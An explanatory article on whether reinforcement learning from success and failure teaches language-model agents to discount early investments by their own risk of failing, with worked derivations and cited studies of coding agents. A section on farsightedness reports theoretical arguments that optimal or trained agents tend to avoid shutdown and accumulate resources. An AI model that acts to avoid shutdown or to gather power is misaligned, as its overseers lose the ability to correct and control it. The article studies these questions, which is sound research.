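# Does reinforcement learning from success and failure teach agents to allow for their own risk of failing?

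## What is the failure-risk discount, and what would it mean to learn it?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and making the actions that lead to good scores more likely. Developers now use it to turn language models into agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by issuing commands, reading the output and choosing what to do next. An agent can go wrong at any step. It may delete a file it needs, misread an error message, or use up its allowance of text before finishing the work. If an action takes effort early and helps only near the end, the agent may fail before it reaches the benefit. The *failure-risk discount* is the amount by which this risk reduces the action's worth.

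Suppose a coding agent has to make a long change to a software project. It can write a suite of tests before changing the code. The suite is an *early investment* because writing it takes steps now, any of which could go wrong, and it helps only later in the same attempt, when a test exposes a mistake.

An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the first command to success, failure or cut-off. The *policy* is the trained model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical training arrangement. An agent writes and runs Python code against simulated everyday applications until it stops on its own or uses up its budget of turns or text. Hidden tests then judge the result, and the agent receives 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A reward like this, which arrives only at the end,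 is an *outcome reward*. It does not distinguish a short success from a long one. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that training may therefore reinforce any policy that preserves the chance of eventual success, however much text it uses. Extra steps reduce the coding agent's expected reward only through the chance that one of them goes wrong or that the budget runs out.

Suppose the agent's *per-step reliability*, q, which is its probability of getting through a step without a fatal error, is 0.999. The change takes fifty steps, and the test suite takes thirty more. If the agent reaches the end, its work is correct 90% of the time with the suite and 70% without. It therefore succeeds in about 83% of episodes when it writes the suite and 67% when it does not. The *value* of a situation is the expected final reward from there on. With a reward of 0 or 1 and no other adjustment, this equals the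 *success probability*, p. If the policy currently writes the suite half the time, the value just before the choice is about 75%. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average at that point, which is about plus eight percentage points for writing the suite and minus eight for skipping it. Training makes actions with positive advantage more likely, so this agent should come to write the suite more often.

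The exact figures aren't available during training, so algorithms estimate them from sampled episodes. Some train a *critic*, a separate network that predicts value and isn't used after training. Pu and colleagues use GRPO, which replaces the critic with a *group baseline*. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight attempts with two successes, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Each attempt's score applies to everything the agent did in that attempt, including the early decision about tests.

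### The discount factor as a chance of survival

Reinforcement learning has long used a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), which is a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, so at γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for 37%. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), uses a γ below 1 in the objective for language-model agents and sets γ to 1 for the older kind of training in which a model gives a single reply.

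One reason to discount is plain impatience. Another is that the agent may not be around to collect. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, work this second reading out, following an earlier argument by Sozou. Let s(t) be the probability that the agent is still running at time t. The *hazard* is the probability of failing in the next moment given no failure so far; formally it is the rate at which the logarithm of s(t) falls. If the hazard is a constant λ, then s(t) = e^(−λt). An agent that is neutral about risk should multiply a reward at time t by s(t), and this is the same as multiplying by γ^t with

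γ = e^(−λ).

For every policy, the value computed with discount γ in a world without danger exactly equals the undiscounted value in a world where the agent has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses γ = 1 − 1/T as a life expectancy on the order of T steps, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps.

The formula assumes that the agent knows the hazard. Fedus and colleagues show that the right discount has a different shape when the agent doesn't know it. If the hazard follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the survival probability is 1/(1 + kt), a hyperbola. It falls more and more slowly as t grows, because an agent that has survived a long time probably has a low hazard. An agent unsure of its own reliability is in a similar position.

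### A designer's discount and an agent's own

The coding agent survives n steps with probability q^n, so q takes the place of γ in the formula, even though nobody chose it. But q is a property of the agent. It can differ from one step to the next, it rises as training improves the agent, and it depends on what the agent decides to do.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, separate a discount that belongs to the environment from an artificial one that a designer adds. Their examples of an environmental discount include an operator switching off a robot and an engine failing in bad weather. They stress that reading the discount as a chance of survival assumes that the ending is independent of the agent's actions. Where the ending depends on states or actions, a constant γ may misdescribe the risk. The coding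 agent's failures do depend on its actions, because a careless command can end an episode that a careful one would have saved.

The discount can depend on the agent's own actions. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), the agent's actions add to a running total of costs, which affects the probability that the episode ends early. The probability that it continues acts as a discount that varies from state to state. But the designers supply the form of this discount and build it into the value estimates, which they don't do for an agent that learns only from success and failure.

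Adding a γ below 1 as a precaution changes what training optimises. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers the case in which episodes end as soon as the agent succeeds or irrecoverably fails. A γ below 1 then favours earlier success, even between policies that succeed equally often, whereas γ = 1 optimises exactly the probability of success. The distortion is small if γ is close enough to 1; for episodes of up to a hundred steps, a γ of about 0.9995 keeps it within five percentage points. The clearest case is γ = 1 with an outcome reward, because any discount on the test suite must then come from the possibility of failing or running out of budget.

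### Three senses of learning the discount

The claim that training teaches an agent to allow for its own failures may be about the objective, the estimates or the behaviour.

The *objective* accounts for the failure risk if the quantity that training is meant to maximise falls when the agent becomes more likely to fail. The success probability in the example falls in this way, because the thirty extra steps multiply it by q^30.

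The *estimates*, the numbers that training computes from sampled episodes, may not reflect the risk even when the objective is sound. Developers cut some episodes off at limits on time or text (*truncated episodes*) and sometimes leave episodes out of the update altogether (*masking*). If they left out every episode in which the coding agent made a fatal error, the remaining episodes would show 90% success with the suite and 70% without it, however reliable the agent was. The comparison would then omit the added risk of a fatal error during the thirty extra steps.

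The *behaviour* tracks the risk if the trained policy makes different choices when its reliability changes. This is a much stronger property, and the coding agent can lack it even if the objective is faultless. Suppose the agent moves to an unfamiliar code base, where its per-step reliability drops from 0.999 to 0.98. It now succeeds in about 18% of episodes if it writes the test suite and 25% if it goes straight to work, so it should skip the tests. But in training its reliability was always close to 0.999, so the rule "always write tests" earned exactly as much reward as the rule "write tests when you are reliable enough to benefit". The agent may have learned either rule, and training on more such episodes would not have separated them. If it learned the simpler one, it carries into the new setting a *stale estimate*, a habit fitted to the reliability it had in training.

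An agent can learn to adjust its behaviour to its reliability only if training includes conditions in which the two rules earn different rewards, and the agent has some cue about which condition it is in. Error messages or its own earlier mistakes might provide this cue. An internal estimate of its chances of success might also work if it has good *calibration*, meaning that the estimated probabilities match actual success rates.

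A discount that designers build in can become inaccurate in the same way. Fedus and colleagues trained an agent in Pathworld, a toy environment where it makes a single choice among paths. Longer paths give larger rewards but expose the agent to danger for longer. Training used a hyperbolic discount in place of actual danger, and the test then introduced real hazards. When the assumed hazard coefficient matched the true one, the average squared error in the agent's valuation of the paths was 0.002. The error was 0.493 when the coefficient was twice the true value and 0.814 when it was half. The mismatched hyperbolic agents still valued the paths more accurately overall than agents with a single fixed γ, so roughly allowing for an uncertain hazard can work better than assuming a precise hazard that is wrong.

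Coding agents in use differ enormously in how often they make the investment. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models that led a public leaderboard in December 2025, using the same 500 software issues. GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 2.4% of the issues and MiniMax M2 on 98.6%. For each model, the rates on solved and unsolved issues differed by at most ten percentage points. A fixed habit would produce this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence of a fixed habit. Whether an attempt failed is a poor guide to how reliable the agent was when it decided whether to write tests, and the study did not vary reliability.

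The study also suggests that the invented figures overstate the value of writing tests. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write test files, it solved 359 issues, the same number as before, and produced about 20% more output text. When told to write none, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues, a difference that chance could explain, and took in about half as much text. An agent may therefore skip tests because they help it little, without making any allowance for failure. To detect a failure-risk discount, an experimenter would have to hold the benefit of the investment fixed and change only the agent's reliability.

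### Farsightedness and power

The question matters beyond software engineering because theoretical work links farsightedness to the pursuit of power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define the power of a situation as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. This result holds at every discount rate, but the required symmetries are hard to satisfy. Their more widely applicable theorems cover the limiting case γ = 1, in which only the long-run average reward matters. From these theorems they conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

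*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that how power-seeking an action is also depends on the discount rate. At γ = 1, staying put is as power-seeking as any other action, because the agent loses nothing by waiting. So a longer horizon does not always lead an agent to seek resources immediately.

Still, the survival reading gives a reason to expect a connection with reliability. An agent that typically fails within a hundred steps has about the same horizon as one with γ = 0.99, so a resource that pays off after a thousand steps is worth almost nothing to it. If the agent were a hundred times more reliable, the same resource may be well worth acquiring. This reasoning doesn't apply to investments that themselves make failure less likely. If a model's behaviour tracks its reliability, it could become more inclined to acquire resources that pay off slowly as it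 improves, even if its goals don't change. Otherwise, it would keep acting as its earlier failure rate warranted. This is an inference from the theory. In the theorems, γ is constant, but an agent's risk of failing can change and depends on what it does.

They also apply only to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, a limit that Turner and colleagues state themselves. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the argument to trained agents. They consider an agent that can accept or avoid shutdown in a situation unlike any it met in training. If n is the number of states that the agent could keep returning to and that meet a condition on the discount factor γ, then at least n out of every n + 1 goals consistent with its training lead it to avoid shutdown, and n grows as γ approaches 1. The proof assumes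 that training gives the agent a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from all those consistent with its training, and that the agent can't reach any familiar state from the new one. Each of these is a large assumption. The result also takes γ as given, so it doesn't show whether an agent would learn the right γ from its own failures.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is sceptical of the whole line of argument. Thorstad notes that the step from keeping options open to accumulating resources lacks extended argument, and that a theorem about most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards is weak evidence of what a particular agent will do with the rewards it has. Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. The same distinction applies to the failure-risk discount, because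 a proof that an unreliable agent would do better to skip the test suite does not show that a trained one skips it.

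## When does a risk of failing later make an early investment worth less?

A high risk of failure is a reason to hold back from some early investments, but for others it makes no difference or is even a reason to go ahead. The three cases here are derivations for an invented agent, not experimental results. The agent receives an outcome reward, and a fatal error at any step ends the episode.

### Case A: saving steps

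An agent with 20 steps of work left could first spend 3 steps writing a script that removes 8 of the 20, for a total of 15 steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability q, the agent succeeds with probability q^20 without the script and q^15 with it. The script raises the success probability from 0.358 to 0.463 at q = 0.95, and from 0.818 to 0.860 at q = 0.99.

At q = 0.95, the agent has a 14% chance of making a fatal error before it finishes the script. That is no reason to skip the script, because an agent that skips it runs the same risk during its first three steps of ordinary work. Writing the script is better whenever it saves more steps than it takes to write, and this break-even point is the same at every q below 1. An agent that never failed would be indifferent, because an outcome reward gives it no reason to save steps except to reduce the risk of failing.

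Reliability does affect the size of the gain. The difference between q^15 and q^20 is largest at about q = 0.944 and shrinks towards zero for agents that almost always fail or almost never do. The advantage of writing the script varies in the same way but never becomes negative.

*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) gives an idea of how many steps a useful resource can save. It describes a method that picks out a small, relevant set of a project's existing tests. With this set, the coding agent SWE-agent needed an average of 58.3 steps per issue instead of 64.6. The agent was given the set. If it had to assemble the set itself, it would save steps overall only if that took fewer than about six. The set also raised the share of issues solved, so it probably reduced mistakes as well as saving steps.

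### Case B: cutting errors

Suppose instead that 3 steps of preparation reduce the agent's error rate by 40% over the next 20 steps. The success probability with preparation is q^3 × (1 − 0.6(1 − q))^20, which is 0.466 at q = 0.95 and 0.860 at q = 0.99. Preparation helps at both levels, and whether it helps again barely depends on q. With an error rate of e = 1 − q, the expected number of fatal errors is about 20e without preparation and 3e + 12e = 15e with it, and both are proportional to e. Preparation raises the success probability if it takes fewer than 8.1 steps at q = 0.95 or 8.0 at q = 0.99.

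The cancellation depends on the cut being proportional. The table compares a proportional cut with two other kinds, each of which also takes 3 steps.

| Effect on the error rate per step | Success at q = 0.95 | Success at q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0.358 | 0.818 |
| Falls by 40% | 0.466 | 0.860 |
| Falls by 0.5 percentage points | 0.341 | 0.878 |
| Falls to 0.5%, whatever it was before | 0.776 | 0.878 |

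If preparation cuts the risk of a fatal error by half a percentage point per step, it is worth more to a reliable agent. It prevents about 0.1 fatal errors over 20 steps at any q, but an unreliable agent is more likely to fail during the three steps of preparation. Below about q = 0.966, the preparation does more harm than good. If preparation instead cuts the risk to a fixed level, it is worth more to an unreliable agent, whose risk falls much further. It stops being worthwhile above about q = 0.994, where the agent is already nearly as reliable as the preparation would make it.

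Whether a real investment makes a proportional or an absolute cut in the error rate has to be measured. A test suite that catches a constant share of mistakes makes a proportional cut. A check against one mistake that all agents make equally often makes an absolute cut, and a tool that does the work in the agent's place may bring the error rate to a fixed level. The experiments by Chen and colleagues don't establish which kind of cut tests make. When told to write test files, GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues it had otherwise failed and failed 27 it had otherwise solved, so its total didn't change. Writing tests may have prevented some errors and caused others, or the differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

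### Case C: something to collect now

An agent has a draft that it can submit now, with a 0.5 chance of passing. Ten more steps of work would raise this chance to 0.8 if the agent makes no fatal error. If q is the probability of avoiding a fatal error at each step, continuing succeeds with probability 0.8 × q^10, which is 0.479 at q = 0.95 and 0.724 at q = 0.99. The agent should submit the draft now if q is below about 0.954, and continue if it is higher.

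Here unreliability does discourage investment. The improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 justifies at most 9 extra steps at q = 0.95, 46 at q = 0.99 and 469 at q = 0.999. An agent that underestimates its reliability will submit too early, and one that overestimates it will keep working on a draft it should have submitted.

Case B needs its own calculation because the preparation changes the error rate, but a single comparison covers Cases A and C. Suppose the direct route takes n steps and leads to a result that passes with probability a. Investing adds d steps in total and raises that probability to b. Investing is better if q^(n+d) × b > q^n × a, which reduces to

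q^d > a/b.

The n steps drop out because the agent faces them either way. In Case A, d is −5 and a equals b, so the condition holds at every q below 1. In Case C, d is 10. For the coding agent that could write a test suite, d is 30 and the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.9, so the break-even point is about q = 0.992. The discount applies even though that agent has nothing to submit when it chooses, because writing the suite exposes a 70% chance of passing to thirty extra steps of risk. In general, the discount appears when an investment puts something the agent could otherwise secure at additional risk.

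Suppose that in Case C a program saves the draft and submits it automatically if the agent makes a fatal error. The ten steps are as risky as before, but they no longer endanger the draft. Continuing then succeeds with probability 0.680 at q = 0.95 and 0.771 at q = 0.99, and the probability exceeds 0.5 at any q above zero.

The burglar problem in optimal stopping theory is a well-known version of Case C. In *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1*, each burglary brings a random return, and a single arrest wipes out everything the burglar has accumulated. *Applications. Markov Models* shows that when returns are always positive, the burglar does best to stop once the total reaches β/(1 − β) times the average return, where β is the chance of escaping arrest on each burglary. The threshold is 19 times the average return at β = 0.95 and 99 times at β = 0.99. Each further burglary risks the whole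 total for one more return, so the case for stopping gets stronger as the total grows.

### Coding agents with a working patch

Coding agents face a choice like Case C whenever their tests pass and they can either submit or keep working. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied about 6,000 recorded runs by eight open models. They replayed the commands, recovered the intermediate versions of each patch and scored them with hidden tests. In about 30% of the runs where one of the agent's own tests passed, the patch still failed the final evaluation. Further work could therefore improve the outcome as well as worsen it.

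In mini-SWE-agent, one of the two programs that connected the models to their tools, Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its tests first passed. In 80–87% of these runs, it then submitted the patch it already had. When it changed a patch after two passing tests, it fixed a broken patch more often than it broke a working one, by about 7 per hundred changed patches. In SWE-agent, the other program, the difference was 8 per hundred, but the model changed its patch four times as often. Stopping after the second pass would have lowered the success rate by 2.8 percentage points in SWE-agent and by only 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent.

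DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by contrast, broke 18 more patches than it repaired for every hundred it changed. Stopping after the second pass would have raised its success rate by 0.9 percentage points, about one standard error, so chance could explain the difference. If the effect is real, the model kept working when it should have submitted, as an agent that made no allowance for its own mistakes would do. But Yang and colleagues compared different models and did not vary one model's reliability.

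The researchers also asked Qwen3.6-27B, at its first passing test, whether to submit. It answered yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases. Under an outcome reward, continuing is the better policy as long as later changes repair even slightly more than they break.

### What breaks the cancellation

The cancellation in Cases A and B depends on a step of investment being as risky as a step of ordinary work. Moderate departures from this make little difference. In Case A, the three steps spent on the script could be up to about 2.7 times as error-prone as the others, and the script would still raise the chance of success. A risk that doesn't depend on the agent's skill matters more. Suppose the script needs a new software package, and installing it ruins the working environment 10% of the time, whichever agent does it. The script still helps at q = 0.95, where the chance of success rises from 0.358 to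 0.417, but at q = 0.99 it falls from 0.818 to 0.774. The more reliable agent should now skip the investment, because it has more to lose from the installation and less to gain from a shorter task.

A step limit also breaks the cancellation, because it ends the episode at a fixed point no matter how careful the agent is. With 17 steps left, the script in Case A is the only route to success. The preparation in Case B guarantees failure if 22 steps are left, because the whole plan needs 23. An agent must therefore compare its plan with the remaining budget before it invests. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of budget awareness, reports that one failure of language-model agents is recognizing late that a task won't fit the budget.

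When rewards accrue along the way, a risk of failing later makes an early investment worth less even if the agent has no draft waiting, because the agent gives up income it would probably survive to collect for later income it may not. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) weights such rewards by the chance of surviving to collect them. Suppose an agent survives each step with probability q and earns 1 for every step it survives, with no time limit. Its expected total is 19 at q = 0.95 and 99 at q = 0.99. If it could give up the first three steps of income to earn 10% more on every later step, the expected total would be 17.9 at q = 0.95 and 105.7 at q = 0.99, so only the more reliable agent should invest.

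### When failure depends on a budget

In all these examples, the agent's risk per step is independent of how well it has done so far, unlike in research on *survival bandits*. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs. Trying an unfamiliar option is an early investment because it may reduce the agent's payoff now but provides information that helps later. In the survival version, gains and losses change the agent's budget, and the process ends if the budget runs out.

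*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) shows that this rule changes when the agent should explore. In the ordinary problem, an agent can use the early rounds to gather information. With a small budget, a few bad early choices can end the process and lose all later rewards, so a successful agent must start with options that already seem good, build up a reserve and then explore. The paper also proves that no policy can keep its losses relatively small in every such problem, because some risk of early ruin is unavoidable.

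A small budget doesn't always make caution optimal, however. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse agents that know the odds and maximise their expected total reward. With an ample budget, such an agent chooses the option with the best average payoff. With a small budget, it favours survival when many rounds remain, but may take large risks when few remain, because its losses can't exceed what it has left.

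One of their examples gives a player a budget of $1 and a choice of two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1, and the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Over three rounds, starting with gold leaves the player with about $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver, assuming the best choices afterward. Gold has the lower average payoff, but a player with $1 can only lose $1. Over ten rounds, silver is the better first choice because a player who is ruined early misses out on many certain dollars from later rounds.

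An outcome reward limits losses in a similar way, because an episode can't score less than 0. If the draft in Case C had only a 0.1 chance of passing, the agent should work the ten extra steps at any reliability above about 0.81. The person who deployed the agent may not want it to take that risk if a failed attempt also destroys files. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a larger penalty for a bad outcome may not deter an agent that can't lose more than its remaining budget. But in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024), agents whose objective penalized ruin itself became more cautious near the end, when few rewards remained to justify the risk.

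Some evidence suggests that language models respond to these incentives. Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin problem to five models available in early 2025. With three rounds to play, the three reasoning models chose gold and the other two chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. The reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when the researchers told them to answer quickly. The researchers present this as a qualitative check. Because the prompt supplied all the odds, the check tested whether the models could calculate the right choice, not whether training had taught them to allow for their own failures.

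*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a betting game in which each model started with 1,000 chips. Most models took fewer risks as the cost of taking part rose. The overall shift in behaviour was 5.65 for Claude and 0.29 for Gemini, which hardly changed. A player with few chips and little time left may do better to gamble, so taking fewer risks is not necessarily the right response to a rising cost.

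## Does a reward for success alone count the agent's own chance of failing?

The objective does count the agent's own chance of failing. Every training episode runs under the current policy, including its mistakes, and the agent is rewarded only if it reaches a correct result. An action that exposes the agent to more mistakes therefore earns less on average, even if the agent has no estimate of its own reliability. But this holds for averages over very many episodes. A real training run estimates advantages from a few attempts, and those estimates can be far off.

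### From the final reward to an early choice

Let J be the average reward per episode. With a reward of 1 or 0 and γ = 1, J is the probability that the current policy succeeds. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, in the direction that raises J fastest, known as the *policy gradient*. But J also depends on how the environment responds to each command, and developers usually have no formula for that.

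Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, start from an identity that solves this problem, which Williams published in 1992 with an algorithm called REINFORCE. If z is any random outcome with probability P(z) under the parameters θ, and F(z) is its score, then

gradient of E[F(z)] = E[F(z) × gradient of log P(z)],

where E stands for the average over outcomes. The identity holds because the gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P.

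Now let z be a whole episode and F(z) its reward, R. The log-probability of an episode is a sum of two kinds of terms: the log-probabilities of the agent's actions and those of the environment's responses. The environment's terms don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient. This leaves

gradient of J = E[R × Σ gradient of log π(a|s)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the steps of the episode.

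Take one of those steps and average R over everything that could follow it. The result is Q(s, a), the success probability once the agent has taken action a. Subtracting the value V(s), which is the success probability just before the action, doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of the available actions always add up to 1. The difference Q − V is the advantage, A, so

gradient of J = E[Σ A(s, a) × gradient of log π(a|s)].

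Q includes the agent's own chance of failing because it averages over continuations from the current policy. A fatal error forty steps later therefore lowers Q for the early action that led to it. If the same later risk follows every option, it shrinks all the advantages in proportion without changing their signs. If one option carries more of the risk than another, its advantage falls.

In Case A, the agent with q = 0.95 succeeds with probability 0.463 if it writes the script and 0.358 if it doesn't. If the policy writes the script 10% of the time, the value before the choice is 0.1 × 0.463 + 0.9 × 0.358, or about 0.369. Writing the script has an advantage of about +0.094 and skipping it about −0.010.

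In 10,000 training episodes, the agent would write the script about 1,000 times and succeed in 463 of those. It would skip the script 9,000 times and succeed in about 3,226. The script therefore appears in 10% of the attempts but 12.6% of the successes, so an algorithm that makes successful behaviour more likely will make the script more common. The policy in this example could be a single number, the log-odds of writing the script. The gradient of J with respect to that number is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.105, or about 0.009. Because the gradient is positive, training raises the number, even though nothing in the policy represents q.

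The factor 0.1 × 0.9 comes from how often the policy makes each choice. If the policy wrote the script in one episode out of a thousand, the gradient would be about ninety times smaller, and if it never wrote the script, the gradient would be zero. For whole answers, Davis and Recht similarly point out that the algorithm has nothing to learn from when neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct one.

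In Case C, where the agent can submit its draft or keep working on it, the sign of the advantage of continuing depends on the agent's reliability. Suppose the policy submits half the time and continues half the time. At q = 0.95, continuing has an advantage of about −0.01, so training makes it rarer. At q = 0.99, the advantage is about +0.11, so training makes it more common. An agent whose reliability rises from 0.95 to 0.99 during training would see this reversal even if the reward and algorithm stayed the same, because the objective applies the failure-risk discount at its current size throughout training.

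The current policy's lapses count too, including failures to use what it has built. Suppose the agent in Case A often forgets the script after writing it and does all 20 steps by hand, for a total of 23 steps. If it uses the script in fewer than about a third of the episodes where it writes one, writing it has a negative advantage, even though an agent that always used the script would gain ten percentage points. Training can then discourage writing scripts before the policy has learned to use them reliably. Training also rewards the agent for using the scripts it does write, so the outcome depends on which habit changes faster.

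### What a designer's discount adds

If a developer also sets γ below 1, each step multiplies the value by γq instead of q, so the risk lowers the value once through actual failures and again through γ.

Discounting makes little difference in Case A. With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.95, the discounted values are 0.398 with the script and 0.293 without it, so the script remains the better choice. In Case C, discounting can change which choice training favours. An agent with q = 0.96 succeeds with probability 0.532 if it continues and 0.5 if it submits. At γ = 0.99, continuing is worth 0.481, so training favours submitting even though it succeeds less often. The discount raises the break-even reliability from about 0.954 to 0.964.

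For the coding agent that could write a test suite, the effect is larger. With γ = 0.99, writing the suite is never worthwhile, even for an agent that makes no fatal errors. Discounting over the thirty extra steps reduces the reward to 74% of its undiscounted value, while the suite raises the chance of passing only from 70% to 90%.

### What common algorithms maximise

Developers of language models seldom use the plain formula. They weight the sampled responses before updating the model, as GRPO does, and usually justify the weights as reducing noise. Davis and Recht show that the weights also determine what training maximises. If p is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, each algorithm they examine performs gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over the questions, where h is some increasing function.

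Plain REINFORCE gives a correct answer a weight of 1 and a wrong answer a weight of 0, and it maximises p itself. *Rejection sampling*, which fine-tunes the model only on its correct answers, maximises a function close to log p. For GRPO, the function is close to arcsin √p, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also derive in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. This result describes an idealised GRPO in which the group is so large that its average and standard deviation match the true ones. The idealised version also leaves out a step in the usual GRPO formula, which divides each response's update by the response's length.

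Davis and Recht write about a single response to a question, but the same algebra applies to an agent's episode because the environment's terms drop out of the gradient, as they did above. For an agent, p is the probability of completing the task, which already includes every way the agent can fail.

Each h rises whenever p rises, so the choice among these algorithms can't change which action training favours on a single task. If writing the script raises the success probability, it also raises log p and arcsin √p. The algorithms differ in how heavily they weight a small change in p, which changes h(p) by roughly that amount times the slope of h. The slope is 1 for REINFORCE, 1/p for rejection sampling and 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO. On a task that the agent completes 10% of the time, rejection sampling therefore weights a small improvement ten times as heavily as REINFORCE does.

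Many developers also add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference model, usually its own earlier version, so training no longer maximises success alone. Yao and colleagues show that an early piece of text affects this penalty both directly and by changing the later text and its penalties. The usual implementation counts only the direct effect. Counting both could make long plans less attractive, whatever the agent's chance of failing, because they contain more text on which the model can drift.

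### A habit shared across tasks

The argument for a single task relies on the policy being able to change its behaviour on that task without changing it on others. A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so a change that makes it write more tests in one project may make it write more in all of them, in which case the slopes matter.

An agent might train equally often on two tasks, succeeding 10% of the time on the hard one and 50% of the time on the easier one. A small increase in its habit of investing early could raise its success probability by 0.02 on the hard task and lower it by 0.05 on the easier one. If a single parameter governs the habit on both tasks, the push on that parameter is 0.02 times the slope at p = 0.1, minus 0.05 times the slope at p = 0.5.

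| Algorithm | Function it climbs | Slope at p = 0.1 | Slope at p = 0.5 | Push on the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | −0.030 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 3.3 | 2 | −0.033 |
| GRPO, dividing by the variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 11.1 | 4 | +0.022 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 10 | 2 | +0.100 |

REINFORCE and GRPO suppress the habit. Rejection sampling reinforces it, and so does a variant of GRPO that Davis and Recht mention, which divides by the variance of the rewards instead of their standard deviation. Only the signs can be compared across rows, because a developer can change the size of any entry by changing the learning rate.

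The number of attempts per task can determine whether the habit gains or loses. For rejection sampling with M attempts, Davis and Recht derive an exact function whose slope is (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p. With eight attempts per task, the slope is 5.7 for the hard task and 2.0 for the easier one, and the habit still gains slightly. With four, the slopes are 3.4 and 1.9, and the habit loses. The hard task yields no success in 66% of groups of four, and the algorithm skips those groups, so the task on which investing helps has less influence.

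All four algorithms would teach the policy to invest on the hard task and not on the easier one if it could tell the two apart and act differently on each. Davis and Recht note more generally that the choice of h does not change the best policy if the model is flexible enough, although it may affect the path that training takes. They also find it hard to guess what the choice does in practice when there are many questions, and they see no reason to prefer any function to p itself.

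Variation in the agent's reliability has the same effect as variation in the tasks. Suppose the coding agent trains on familiar projects, with a per-step reliability of 0.999, and on unfamiliar ones, with a per-step reliability of 0.98. Writing the test suite raises its success rate by about 16 percentage points on the familiar projects and lowers it by nearly 8 on the unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that the agent has a single habit for both kinds of project and currently writes the suite half the time. REINFORCE will strengthen the habit of writing it unless unfamiliar projects make up more than 68% of the training episodes. For idealised GRPO, the threshold is 67%. For rejection sampling, it is 39%, because that method gives more weight to the projects on which the agent usually fails.

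In each case, training counts the agent's failures correctly, but the agent still learns a rule that is wrong for some of its projects. A habit shared across tasks reflects a weighted average of gains and losses over the training tasks, with weights that depend on the algorithm, rather than the risk in the task at hand.

### Habits that spread alongside success

Training can also make a habit more common when the habit doesn't help the agent succeed. Suppose an agent reads the instructions carefully in half of its attempts at a task. In those attempts, it succeeds 60% of the time and writes tests 80% of the time. In the other half, it reads carelessly, succeeds 20% of the time and writes tests 20% of the time. The tests do not affect success. The agent writes tests in 50% of all attempts, but in 65% of the successful ones. As training makes careful reading more common, test-writing rises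 towards 80%. The advantage of writing a test is zero throughout, and the whole increase comes from the advantage of reading carefully.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this *trait hitchhiking* and describe it with an equation that George Price devised in 1970 for evolutionary biology. A trait is any property that one can score for an attempt, such as whether it contains a test. Let s be the trait's score and ω the factor by which one training update multiplies the probability of that attempt. The change in the trait's average level is then

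change = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs].

The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive if the update raises the probability of attempts that show the trait more than it raises the probability of other attempts. The other term accounts for any change, Δs, that the update makes to the score of a given attempt. This term is zero for a trait that is visible in the attempt itself, such as containing a test, because updating the model does not change what the attempt contains.

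In Case A, if an update makes the new policy reproduce the old policy's successful episodes in their existing proportions and none of its failures, ω is 1/0.369, or about 2.7, for each success and 0 for each failure. The covariance is 0.026, and the share of episodes with the script rises from 10% to 12.6%. If q stayed at 0.95 and the same update were possible each time, the script would appear in more than half of the episodes after nine rounds.

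With this idealised update, the change in a trait equals its covariance with reward divided by the average reward. Actual updates are smaller and less regular, so the equation uses the covariance with ω instead. A trait's correlation with reward matters only to the extent that training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

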